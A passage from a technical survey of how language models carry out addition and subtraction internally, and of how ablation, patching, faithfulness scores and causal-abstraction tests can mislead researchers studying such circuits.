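where NL is the correct answer's score divided by the highest score of any answer. The circuit of selected heads and all MLP layers reached 0.97 for addition and 0.98 for subtraction. Keeping only about 1.5% of the neurons in the later MLP layers still gave high values. But a high F is not the same as high accuracy. If the correct answer scores 19.6 and a wrong one scores 20, NL is 0.98 and the model gives the wrong answer.

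Nikankin and colleagues tested the names by setting all neurons of one heuristic to zero and comparing accuracy on 100 questions that fit the heuristic with accuracy on 100 that did not. For "first number is even", 226−68 belongs to the first group and 227−68 to the second. For most heuristics, accuracy fell more on the matching questions, where it dropped by an average of 29 points from 95%. About 70% of the original accuracy on those questions therefore remained after the neurons named after them were removed. The researchers explain this by noting that some neurons miss many of the questions their name covers, and that other heuristics support the same answer.

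A second test removed several heuristics at once. For each question, the researchers zeroed the neurons with the highest matching scores for the heuristics that applied to it. Accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons whose heuristics did not apply. They repeated the test on Pythia-6.9B at several stages of training, and zeroing 25 neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero each time.

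Part of this result follows from how the neurons were named. A neuron was named after a range of answers because it was active on questions with answers in that range and promoted the correct ones. Removing it therefore reduces support for the correct answer almost by definition, while a neuron named after another range contributed little to begin with. The naming rule doesn't guarantee that so few neurons would decide the outcome. As a control, removing neurons that support the answer equally strongly but fit none of the five types would show whether classifying neurons adds anything to knowing which ones help.

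The model's mistakes also fail to support the simplest version of the account, in which the model answers wrongly because no heuristic covers the question. In a sample of 50 right and 50 wrong answers, the wrongly answered questions had more matching neurons than the correctly answered ones. But those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct answer, which Nikankin and colleagues take to be the main cause of failure.

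### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from how a model represents a single number. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where the models get 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. Their claim is that the residual stream at the token for a number a is approximately

h(a) = C · B(a)

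B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a fitted matrix. One term grows steadily with a and the others go round in circles. A single circle with a steady climb is a helix, so Kantamneni and Tegmark call this structure with four circles a generalised helix.

The periods 2, 5 and 10 all ignore multiples of 10, so those circles carry only the last digit. The line and the circle with period 100 carry the size. To add two numbers, a model could add their angles, as in the Clock algorithm for modular addition. For 36+59:

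| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of angles | Remainder of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 1 |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The last row would be enough if it were perfectly precise, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on that circle. The shorter periods fix the last digit, so the size only has to be accurate enough to choose between 85, 95 and 105. The line alone would be a poor basis for addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line closely to GPT-J's representations of numbers (R² = 0.997), but adding numbers along it gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums below 100.

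When the units digits add up to 10 or more, the period-10 circle wraps round and the other terms already include the extra ten, so no step in this method corresponds to "make carry".

### Testing the helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a corrupted question a'+b, patched in the fitted helix for a, and measured how much the score of a+b rose. To set a ceiling, they patched in the model's real vector for a. They compared the helix with two other fits that had the same number of dimensions, one using the nine main directions of variation (PCA) and the other a polynomial. The table gives each fit's effect at its best layer as a share of the ceiling.

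| Task | Helix | PCA | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| a+b | 86% | 73% | 37% |
| a−23 | 95% | 83% | 39% |
| a×1.5 | 66% | 85% | 62% |

For addition and subtracting 23, the helix contains most of what the model uses, and it does better than PCA, which chooses directions only because the numbers vary along them. The helix also fit numbers left out of the fitting and failed to fit when the researchers shuffled the order of the numbers, so the fit isn't an artefact of having many terms. Removing the helix directions from the residual stream hurt performance on addition about as much as removing the whole vector. PCA did better for multiplication by 1.5 and two of the other tasks, so the vectors hold useful number information that the helix misses.

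These patches test how the model represents a, not how it adds or subtracts. The subtraction task is also easy because the second number is always 23 and the answer is never negative.

In Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of addition in GPT-J, a small set of heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copies the helices of a and b to the last token. MLP layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for a+b, and MLP layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the answers. The evidence for this division is reasonably good. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching them all, and 11 of the 20 behaved as carriers of a and b. The input to neurons in the earlier MLP layers varies mainly with a and b separately, while from layer 19 onwards it varies mainly with a+b.

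The fit is looser for single neurons. GPT-J could still answer 80% of the test questions when the researchers kept about 1% of its neurons and set the others to their averages. When they then replaced the kept neurons' inputs with fitted waves and lines in a, b and a+b, GPT-J performed roughly 75% as well as it did with the real inputs. If both figures refer to the same set of neurons, the model answers about 60% of the questions with the fitted inputs.

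Kantamneni and Tegmark say that they could not isolate how the model gets from the helices of a and b to the helix of a+b. The Clock and the Pizza differ in that step, so finding helices before and after it is compatible with either algorithm, or with a set of neurons that each handle some of the cases. "Clock" is therefore still a hypothesis here, and "helix" is the better-supported name. Zhong and colleagues' test for dependence on a−b might help to decide whether the model uses the Clock.

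GPT-J's mistakes are separate evidence about carrying. When it gives a wrong number, the answer is 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. If lost carries caused the answers that are 10 too low, the units digits in those questions should usually sum to 10 or more. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant difference in how often this happened between these errors and the others. The sample contains more than 400 answers that were 10 too low, so a strong effect would have been hard to miss, and a missing "make carry" is probably not the cause. The two researchers conclude that the later layers decode the helix incorrectly, because the scores for possible answers rise and fall with a period of 10 and answers 10 away from the correct one also score highly.

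### Where the two accounts disagree

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do not use a robust algorithm for arithmetic, while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they do, at least for addition. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

| | Heuristic neurons | Number helix |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the name | single neurons | the vector for a number in the residual stream |
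| Model studied most closely | Llama3-8B | GPT-J |
| Numbers | 0 to 300 | 0 to 99 |
| Main intervention | zero the neurons with a given name | patch in the fitted helix |
| Left unexplained | 9% of top neurons have no name; about 70% of accuracy survives the removal of one type | 14% of the patching effect for addition; about a quarter of performance at the neurons; the step from a and b to a+b |

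Much of the conflict disappears because the helix describes the information available to a neuron, while a heuristic describes when the neuron is most active. For example, a neuron's activity might be a smooth wave with period 10 in the first number, highest when that number ends in 6. In the helix account, the neuron gets this wave from one of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues name a neuron using only the questions that activate it most. Here the top tenth are exactly those whose first number ends in 6, so the neuron gets a perfect score for the pattern "first number ends in 6". A range heuristic can likewise come from the line or the slow circle.

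Some neurons fit the heuristic account better than the helix. Nikankin and colleagues show one that responds to subtractions whose answer is a multiple of 8, a period the helix doesn't have. Others respond when the two numbers are equal. If such neurons contributed much to the model's arithmetic, the helix would be an incomplete account of the MLP layers even though it describes the numbers well. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) also supports the heuristic account. The researchers split the attention of Llama-3.1-8B into smaller units and found that each arithmetic unit fetches certain operands by several unrelated rules.

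The main disagreement is whether a single rule governs all the neurons. If the model adds angles, the neurons for 36+59 and 37+59 should differ by the same rotation as those for any other two sums one apart. A collection of separate heuristics need not be so regular and could leave one particular sum uncovered. Neither study tested this directly. The answer may also differ between models. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the a+b helix had a weaker effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and suspect that its different type of MLP layer leads it to use other methods. The most detailed evidence for the heuristics account comes from the Llama family, while GPT-J got only 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right on the wider range of numbers that Nikankin and colleagues used.

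### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described an addition circuit that fits parts of both accounts. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing its MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose learned units are easier to interpret than neurons. For 36+59, they found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum, and the other maps a final 6 and a final 9 to a final 5, much like a lookup table. Together the two results give 95.

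The lookup units resemble heuristics, since each responds to a particular pair of final digits, but the split between last digit and size is the same as in the helix. Lindsey and colleagues also intervened on the lookup units to check that answers depended on them. If the two-path account is right, disturbing the last-digit path should give answers like 94 or 97, which are near the correct sum but have the wrong final digit. Disturbing the size path should give 85 or 105, which have the right final digit but the wrong size. GPT-J makes the second kind of mistake without any intervention. Almost three quarters of its wrong numbers are off by exactly 10, so its last digit can evidently be right when the size is wrong.

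The last-digit path doesn't account for the carry. The digits 6 and 9 make 15, so the extra ten has to be added somewhere. If the size path adds the whole numbers approximately, its sum already includes that ten, and no unit has to represent "carry".

### The missing minus sign

None of the accounts above covers subtraction with a negative answer, which is the hardest kind. Nikankin and colleagues excluded such questions, and Kantamneni and Tegmark tested only the subtraction of 23 from numbers of 23 or more. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* reports tests of eight pretrained models from four families that included questions with negative answers. The models were much less accurate at subtraction than at addition, and their errors were concentrated on these questions. They often gave the right magnitude but left out the minus sign, for example answering 23 for 36−59, so their accuracy on these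 questions rose when the researchers ignored the sign in scoring.

Probes could still read the correct sign. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* concludes that the models represent the sign but do not pass it on to the output.

The probes don't quite establish that. Suppose that the vector at the last token contains the two numbers along different directions u and v, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other:

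h = a·u + b·v + other terms

A linear probe can learn the weights w = u − v. Applied to h, these give a − b plus whatever the other terms contribute. The difference a − b is positive when a is larger and negative when b is larger, so the probe does the comparison itself and needs only the two numbers from the model. GPT-J does keep both numbers at the last token while it adds. Finding the sign takes little precision unless the numbers are close, so a line too inexact for addition could be enough. If this is what happens, the probe should make most of its errors on questions such as 58−59.

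Even if the model does compare the numbers, later layers may not use the result when they choose between "−" and a digit. The comparison could lie along a direction that those layers ignore, or other signals could outweigh it. A researcher can find out by changing the signal that the probe reads:

h' = h + αw

If the model uses this direction for the sign, moving h one way along it on 36−59 should make a minus sign more likely, and moving h the other way on 59−36 should make one less likely. If no reasonable value of α has an effect, the probe has found information that the output does not depend on. A random direction of the same length would be the control, since large changes to h can disrupt almost any behavior.

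The correct size of the answer suggests that the models don't ignore the order of the numbers. On the period-10 circle, 36−59 gives 7, because −23 has remainder 7 when divided by 10. To write 23, the model must subtract 36 from 59 or calculate the distance between them in a way that gives the same result for either order. In the first case, some part of the model uses a comparison of the two numbers to choose the digits, but the model doesn't use it to choose the sign token. The small subtraction models, by contrast, output the sign first and attend to it afterwards.

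Giving the pretrained models a few worked examples helped only modestly. *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* reports that models trained further to follow instructions get the sign right almost every time. This is consistent with the pretrained models already encoding the sign and lacking only the last connection to the output, but the further training could also have created a new comparison of the two numbers. Adding αw to both versions of a model would help to separate these explanations. If the same direction controls the minus sign only after tuning, the training probably connected an existing signal.

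*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) reports such an intervention on number comparison. Models were asked questions such as whether 1923 is greater than 1987, the comparison that determines the sign of 1923−1987. In Qwen2.5-3b, the outputs of two heads in layer 24 separated "yes" questions from "no" questions along one main direction. Adding multiples of that direction to a head's output shifted the model's preference almost in proportion and often reversed the answer. This is evidence that the model uses the direction, which a probe alone can't provide. It doesn't fully identify the feature, because a direction that just favours "Yes" over "No" would have the same effect. Asking whether 1923 is *less* than 1987 would distinguish the two, because a comparison signal should stay the same as in the original question while a "Yes" signal should reverse.

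Bhardia and colleagues also infer that the comparison does not exist before layer 24, because the two kinds of question overlap when that layer's input is plotted along its two main directions of variation. This is as risky as inferring from a probe that a model uses a signal, since a model can use a signal far too small to appear in such a plot. A probe might well have found such a signal here. The other Qwen models had similar heads, but in Llama3-8b-instruct and Gemma2-9b-instruct the comparison appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. All the models answered at least 98% of the questions correctly, so their accuracy did not reveal this difference.

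## How ablation results mislead about components

Many claims in the preceding sections rest on experiments in which researchers removed a head or a neuron. Such experiments can understate a component's importance if other components compensate for its loss, or overstate it if the value substituted for its output disrupts the rest of the model.

### Backups that start working after an ablation

In the earlier example, the two heads that write the same borrow bit were always active, but a backup can also stay inactive until the main component fails. In 345−129=216, the tens digit is 1 with the borrow and 2 without it. Suppose the digit 2 always has a score of 2, and two heads supply the score of the digit 1. Head A adds 5 when the units column borrows. Head B, in a later layer, adds nothing if the residual stream contains A's signal. If the signal is missing, B reads the units digits itself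 and adds 4 when they require a borrow.

| Heads removed | A adds | B adds | Score of 1 | Score of 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 216 |
| A | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 216 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 216 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 226 |

If every borrowing question works like this one, ablating either head alone leaves accuracy on them at 100%, and ablating both reduces it to 0%. A researcher who tested one head at a time would conclude that neither matters. Measuring what each head adds in the intact model would reveal head A's role but not head B's.

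McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in a language model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact and measured two quantities for each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred next token. The total effect is how much that score drops when the layer's output is replaced with its output on another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. Without compensation, it should be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. At middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the lost score.

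Part of that 70% comes from late MLP layers rather than backups. These layers often lower the score of the preferred token, and they lower it less once the attention layer that promoted it is removed. Suppose a head adds 5 to the score and a later MLP layer responds by subtracting 3.5. Removing the head then lowers the score by only 1.5, even though no other component has replaced it. Ablating both components distinguishes the two cases. If the second component is a backup, removing both does far more damage than removing either one. In this example, removing both lowers the score by 1.5, the same as removing the head alone.

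Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in single attention heads on ordinary text. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect

For head A above, this is −1 − (−5) = 4. They found self-repair in many late heads across several model families and sizes, but it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

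Even heads in the last layer showed some self-repair, with no later head or MLP layer to compensate. The cause is layer normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a factor S proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the factor falls to S' and everything left in the stream counts for more:

change in score = (S/S' − 1) × original score + (S/S') × change in direct effect

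If the original score is 10, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S' is 1.02, then ablating the head changes the score by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5, so a 2% rescaling hides more than a third of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

The search used to map subtraction in the mixed models missed borrow nodes that the model could do without individually but not together. The sweep of Llama-7B's 1,024 heads could have the same problem because it ablated them one at a time, and some of the many heads whose removal barely reduced accuracy may compensate for one another.

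The remedy is to ablate components in groups, but researchers have to choose which groups to test, and Llama-7B's heads alone form 523,776 pairs. McGrath and colleagues' method can narrow the choice by showing which later components contribute more after an ablation. In the example, it would identify head B, whose contribution rises from 0 to 4. McGrath and colleagues left ablating several components at once to later work. A fixed group may also miss some backups. When Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model, the neurons that compensated varied between prompts, and no neuron ranked among the top ten compensators on more than 16% of the tokens they examined.

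### Replacement values that cause damage themselves

Ablating a large group of components makes another problem worse, because the rest of the network then receives a combination of signals that it never met in training. Li and Janson, who separated the deletion of information from the insertion of false information, propose a way to measure deletion with as little of the other effect as possible. Their optimal ablation replaces the component's output with the constant

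a* = the value of a that minimises the average of loss(M(x; h ← a), M(x))

The loss compares the ablated model's predictions with the intact model's. Like zero, mean and resample ablation, this method removes all the information the component carried about the question, but it causes the least damage of any method that does so. All these methods delete the same amount of information, so any extra damage under another one must come from false information.

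The borrow head from the first section shows the benefit of optimal ablation. Zero or mean ablation gave an error rate of 45% or 55%, depending on the head's code and the later layer's cut-off. Optimal ablation gives 45% in every version, because the best constant is always one that the later layer reads as "no borrow".

Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 Small with indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model reads a sentence that names two people, one of whom then gives something away, and it has to name the other. The second column of the table shows the damage from optimal ablation relative to the damage from each method, for the median head or MLP layer. The third shows how well each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from patching with sentences that differ only in the names.

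| Method | Damage from optimal ablation, relative to this method | Rank correlation with patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical component, almost 90% of the damage from zero ablation was unrelated to lost information. Zero ablation was also the worst method for ranking the components, so it exaggerates the importance of some components more than others.

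The task closest to arithmetic in their study is Greater-Than, in which the model reads that a conflict began in, say, 1812 and completes the sentence with a later year. Other researchers had mapped a circuit for this task by hand. Under mean, resample or counterfactual ablation of everything outside the circuit, an automatic search found smaller circuits with 70 to 84% less loss than the hand-mapped one. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 42% less loss. Much of the hand-mapped circuit's apparent weakness therefore came from the values that ablation substituted for the excluded components' outputs.

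The same reasoning applies to the gap between 0.94 and 0.62 in the five-digit addition model, because mean and resample ablation delete the same information from the unmapped nodes. The 270 sign neurons in the one-layer subtraction model are a more serious case, because zeroing them did more harm than losing the sign information could explain. Optimal ablation would show how much of that harm remains when the replacement values are chosen to minimize it.

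The method requires training the constants for each component or circuit and each set of questions. It also doesn't prevent backups from hiding a component's importance. In the two-head example, the answer stays correct when zero replaces A's output, so replacing it with the best constant won't show that A matters either.

### One circuit, many scores

A circuit's faithfulness score is supposed to measure how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. The studies differed in whether they ablated whole nodes or single edges (the connections from one node to another), what replacement value they used, which token positions they ablated, and whether they ablated the circuit or everything else.

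Miller and his co-authors rescored an indirect object identification (IOI) circuit that its discoverers had scored at 87%. The score is the share of the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one that remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score, and the median was well above 100% when they also took the circuit's token positions into account. Replacing activations with resampled values gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and ablating at every position lowered the scores further. Some combinations of these choices scored below 0%, meaning that the circuit preferred the wrong name.

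A circuit's score also depends on whether we average before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full model prefers the correct answer by 10 points on one question and by 1 on another, while the circuit prefers it by 8 and by 2. Averaging first gives (8 + 2) / (10 + 1) = 91%, while averaging the percentages for each question gives (80% + 200%) / 2 = 140%. Neither result shows that the circuit's preference is too weak on one question and too strong on the other. Miller and colleagues found a wide spread of this kind in the IOI circuit, with some sentences scoring tens of thousands of per cent.

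These differences can change which components belong to the circuit. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that a compiler had built to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x", so they knew exactly what each connection carried. One connection supplied only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Resampling from another input leaves that information intact, so the connection looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the connection look essential. Both conclusions are correct because the two ablations test different things. Three automatic search methods had seemed to make mistakes on this model, but they recovered the circuit perfectly once the researchers compared their results with the circuit defined by the same type of ablation.

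In arithmetic, the operation feature OPR has the same ambiguity. If a head copies only the operation token, its output never varies across a test set that contains only subtractions, so mean and resample ablation have no effect and the head seems to play no part in subtraction. If the set mixes additions and subtractions, the same ablations remove information the model needs. Whether the head belongs to "the subtraction circuit" depends on whether recognising a subtraction is part of the task.

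Scores from different arithmetic studies are hard to compare for the same reason. The 0.94 for the five-digit addition model is the share of accuracy retained, while the 0.97 for addition in Llama3-8B is based on answer scores, so the higher figure is not evidence that Llama3-8B's circuit is more complete. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state their ablation procedure exactly and match it to the claim, using edge ablations for claims about edges and position-specific ablations for claims about positions.

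### A benchmark that fixes the choices

A common benchmark makes the scores of different search methods comparable. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) provides one with four tasks, including addition and subtraction of one- and two-digit numbers. The arithmetic set has about 75,000 questions in six wordings. Each question comes with a fixed counterfactual, another question that supplies the replacement values, so scores can't differ because users chose different counterfactuals.

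The score f has the same form as the faithfulness score F of Nikankin and colleagues, with 0 for a model in which everything is ablated and 1 for the full model. It is based on how strongly the model prefers the original question's answer to the counterfactual's. Instead of judging one circuit, the benchmark asks each method for circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. It then calculates two areas:

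CPR = area under f across all sizes

CMD = area between f and 1 across all sizes

CPR rewards circuits that perform well, while CMD penalises any departure from the full model. If a circuit reaches f = 1.3 by leaving out components that lower the correct digit's score, its CPR improves, but it adds 0.3 to the distance that CMD measures. CMD is more relevant to a claim about the model's algorithm, because such components are part of that algorithm.

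The benchmark's models differ widely in how well they can do the task.

| Model | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 88% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65% | 43% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 37% | 29% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0% | 10% |

Only the Llama model is suitable for studying how correct subtraction works, because a faithful circuit in the Qwen model would mostly explain wrong answers.

Mueller and colleagues found that, across all four tasks, the best ways to locate circuits were to estimate each component's effect from gradients and to learn which components to keep. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results, in a competition based on the benchmark, from combining several methods and from discarding components whose measured contribution was unstable. The benefit of discarding unstable components fits the evidence on self-repair, since a component's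 measured effect can change a good deal from one prompt to another.

The benchmark makes methods easier to compare, but it can't settle most of the disputes about carries. With two-digit numbers, a carry can pass through at most one column that sums to 9, as in 55+45=100, so a circuit could fail on longer cascades without lowering its score. A good circuit score also doesn't show what any component computes. A separate part of the benchmark tests whether methods can find where a model stores a particular variable. Distributed alignment search (DAS) did best on that part. It trains a direction, or a set of directions, until patching along it changes the answer as a hypothesis predicts. DAS also produced the best-known false positive in subspace patching.

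### Directions that work only when patched

Patching along a direction changes one aspect of a component's output and leaves the rest alone. If h is the output on the current question, h' the output on another question and v a direction of length 1, the patched output is

h + (v·h' − v·h) v

This is useful when a head or an MLP layer carries several signals at once, but *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* shows that it can create a signal that the network never uses. The demonstration is a network with three hidden values. For an input x, they are h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x, and the output is 0×h1 + 2×h2 + 1×h3 = x. Nothing reads h1. The output would respond to h2, but h2 is always zero. Only h3 carries the input to the output. With x = 1, and patches taken from a run with x = 5, the results are:

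| Patched | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2, as separate values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The single direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch works as well as patching h3, even though it doesn't change h3. The two runs differ along the patched direction only because of h1, but the patch also changes h2, which does affect the output. Copying the full values of h1 and h2 has no effect because h2 then stays at its normal value of zero.

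The researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small on the IOI task. Some attention heads send a signal about the position of the repeated name, and later heads use it. MLP layer 8 lies between them, but earlier work had found no important role for this layer. The researchers used DAS to find a direction in the layer and, for comparison, another in the residual stream, which does carry the signal.

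| What they patched | Reduction in preference for the right name | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that nothing reads | 127.5% | 63.1% |

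Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helped the model, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of the preference. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that later layers can't read. In the residual stream, the same removal made little difference. The researchers acknowledge that the MLP layer might instead contain two real signals that cancel each other out, but they find this implausible because their argument predicts such a pair in practically every MLP layer between two communicating components.

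Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard these effects as facts about how networks represent information. They argue that a direction can describe a signal well even if part of the direction does not affect later layers, because a network's normal activity need not avoid such directions. They also apply the check from the table to the three-value network and find that it rejects h3, the one direction everybody accepts. By their calculation, only 20% of the effect remains, with an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

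That last argument depends on using the readable part of h3, (0, 0.4, 0.2), without rescaling it, but patching as defined above requires a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5, so h3 passes the check. The readable part of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way as that of h3, so it passes too, and the check can't distinguish the good direction from the bad one in this network. The original paper acknowledges that the roles in its small network are partly a matter of description, since rotating the hidden values exchanges them. The evidence from GPT-2 Small is therefore more important.

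Wu, Geiger and colleagues also dispute that evidence. They interpret the result as a failure to find any structure, because only 4.2% of answers flipped, while their own DAS studies routinely reach much higher rates, around 85% in one case. The defence of the 46.7% figure is that several components usually share a signal, so one of them can matter without flipping an answer alone. Both points are reasonable. A researcher who required most answers to flip would have rejected the MLP direction, while one who ranked components by their effect on the scores might have added it to the circuit.

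*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) uses patching of the whole state as the reference, and by that standard the network doesn't produce the MLP direction's effect. The comparison still needs some judgement, because the accepted direction in the residual stream also had a larger effect than the whole stream (140.7% against 123.6%). A patch along one direction never moves the output further than the full difference between the two runs, but even a small patch can activate an unused path. If a whole-component patch has no effect, a backup may be responsible, so researchers should repeat the patch on a group of components before they dismiss the direction.

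The helix patches in GPT-J are less exposed to this problem than a DAS direction, because Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the helix to the numbers, not to its effect on the answer, and compared it with patching the model's whole vector. The test proposed earlier for the missing minus sign is more exposed. It adds a multiple of a probe's direction to the residual stream, and later layers may not normally respond to that direction. In a model that answers 23 to 36−59, copying the whole final vector from that question into 59−36 would not produce a minus sign. If adding the probe's direction did produce one, that would show that later layers can write the sign, but not that the model ordinarily uses its comparison of the two numbers to do so.

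## Testing whether a name fits the computation

A head can matter for subtraction and still be misnamed. Suppose a head attends to the two units digits, D and D', and ablating it makes the model predict the tens digit less accurately. A researcher might call the head "borrow" (D < D'), "greater than" (D > D') or "digits differ" (D ≠ D').

| Units digits | Example | Share of random pairs | Borrow | Greater than | Digits differ |
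|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D < D' | 5, 9 | 45% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D = D' | 9, 9 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D > D' | 9, 3 | 45% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

"Borrow" and "digits differ" agree on 55% of pairs, and only pairs with a larger first digit separate them. "Borrow" and "greater than" look like near opposites, but a network can use 0 where a researcher would use 1. With its values reversed, "greater than" agrees with "borrow" on 90% of pairs, and only equal digits separate the two. (If "greater than" includes equal digits, as in one definition of GT, it is the borrow with its values reversed, and no experiment could tell them apart.)

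Swaps between questions avoid the problem of reversed values, because each name then predicts only whether the signal changes.

| Swap between | Borrow | Greater than | Digits differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| D < D' and D > D' | changes | changes | same |
| D < D' and D = D' | changes | same | changes |
| D = D' and D > D' | same | changes | changes |

The obvious test for a borrow head, in the first row, rules out only "digits differ". Ruling out "greater than" as well requires a question with equal units digits, such as 349−129. The general rule is to list the most similar alternative names, work out what each predicts, and test on inputs where the predictions differ. Other inputs can confirm that the component matters, but they can't distinguish between the names.

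Published experiments on arithmetic follow this rule to very different degrees.

| Claimed feature | Near rival | Inputs that separate them | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SV, the resolved carry | the base sum of the units | same carry, different units digits | swaps, which fit SV |
| ST, the three-valued carry | a two-valued carry | digit sums of 8 and 9 | clusters in PCA plots, but no such swap |
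| GT | the three-valued comparison MT | equal digits | ablations, which fit both |
| Clock | Pizza | numbers on opposite sides of a circle | accuracy with one circle, which separated them |
| Neuron for a particular final digit | a smooth wave with period 10 | neighbouring final digits | strongest activations, which fit both |

### Swapping values in the algorithm and the model

Causal abstraction extends such tests from one name to a whole algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the theory, and Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to define what it means for a system to implement an algorithm. A test has four steps:

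1. Write the algorithm as a set of variables, each calculated from earlier ones.
2. Map each variable to a part of the model, with a rule for translating that part's activity into a value.
3. Run the algorithm and the model on a base question, but give one variable, and the matching part of the model, the value from a source question.
4. Compare the two outputs.

The algorithm describes the model exactly if, for every intervention i on the model,

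τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the model, H is the algorithm, ω(i) is the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ maps the model's activity to the algorithm's values. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, this equation does not specify where the model represents each variable. A claim about a particular head requires the stricter version, constructive abstraction, which assigns each variable a separate part of the model.

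In one example, the base question is 562−347=215 and the source is 978−251=727. The borrow from the units column is 1 in the base and 0 in the source. If the algorithm uses the source's 0 in the base question, the units digit is still (2−7) mod 10 = 5, the tens digit is 6−4−0 = 2 and the hundreds digit is 5−3 = 2, so the output is 225. The researcher copies the suspected head's output from the source run into the base run. If the model also outputs 225, the swap counts as a match. Neither question has the answer 225, so the model can't produce it by giving the original answer or copying the source's.

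Interchange accuracy is the share of swaps that match:

interchange accuracy = swaps with the same output from model and algorithm / all swaps tested

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes this share as a measure of how closely an algorithm approximates a model. A head can still score high under the wrong name. Suppose that in a hypothetical network, one head writes 1 when D ≤ D', another writes 1 when D = D', and a later layer borrows if the first signal is 1 and the second is 0. The network always subtracts correctly. If a researcher calls the first head "borrow" and swaps its output between random questions, the interchange accuracy is 86.5%. A head that the network never used would score 50.5%, because two random questions agree that often on whether the units borrow. The first head's score therefore looks good for a slightly noisy borrow head.

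All the mismatches occur in swaps that involve equal digits. Without those swaps, the score rises to 100%. On swaps where only the source question has equal units digits, the score falls to 0%. Twenty random swaps would show no mismatch about 5% of the time, but a single swap from this last group would reveal one.

The right name can also depend on which parts the researcher groups together. Geiger, Harding and Icard build a small network that decides whether two pairs of inputs show the same relation, "same" or "different". For the first pair, x1 and x2, it has two neurons:

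h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

The two outputs are equal only when the inputs are equal, so the pair of neurons represents "same". If the inputs were the digits D and D', h1 alone would represent "greater than" and h2 "borrow", but representing "digits differ" would require both.

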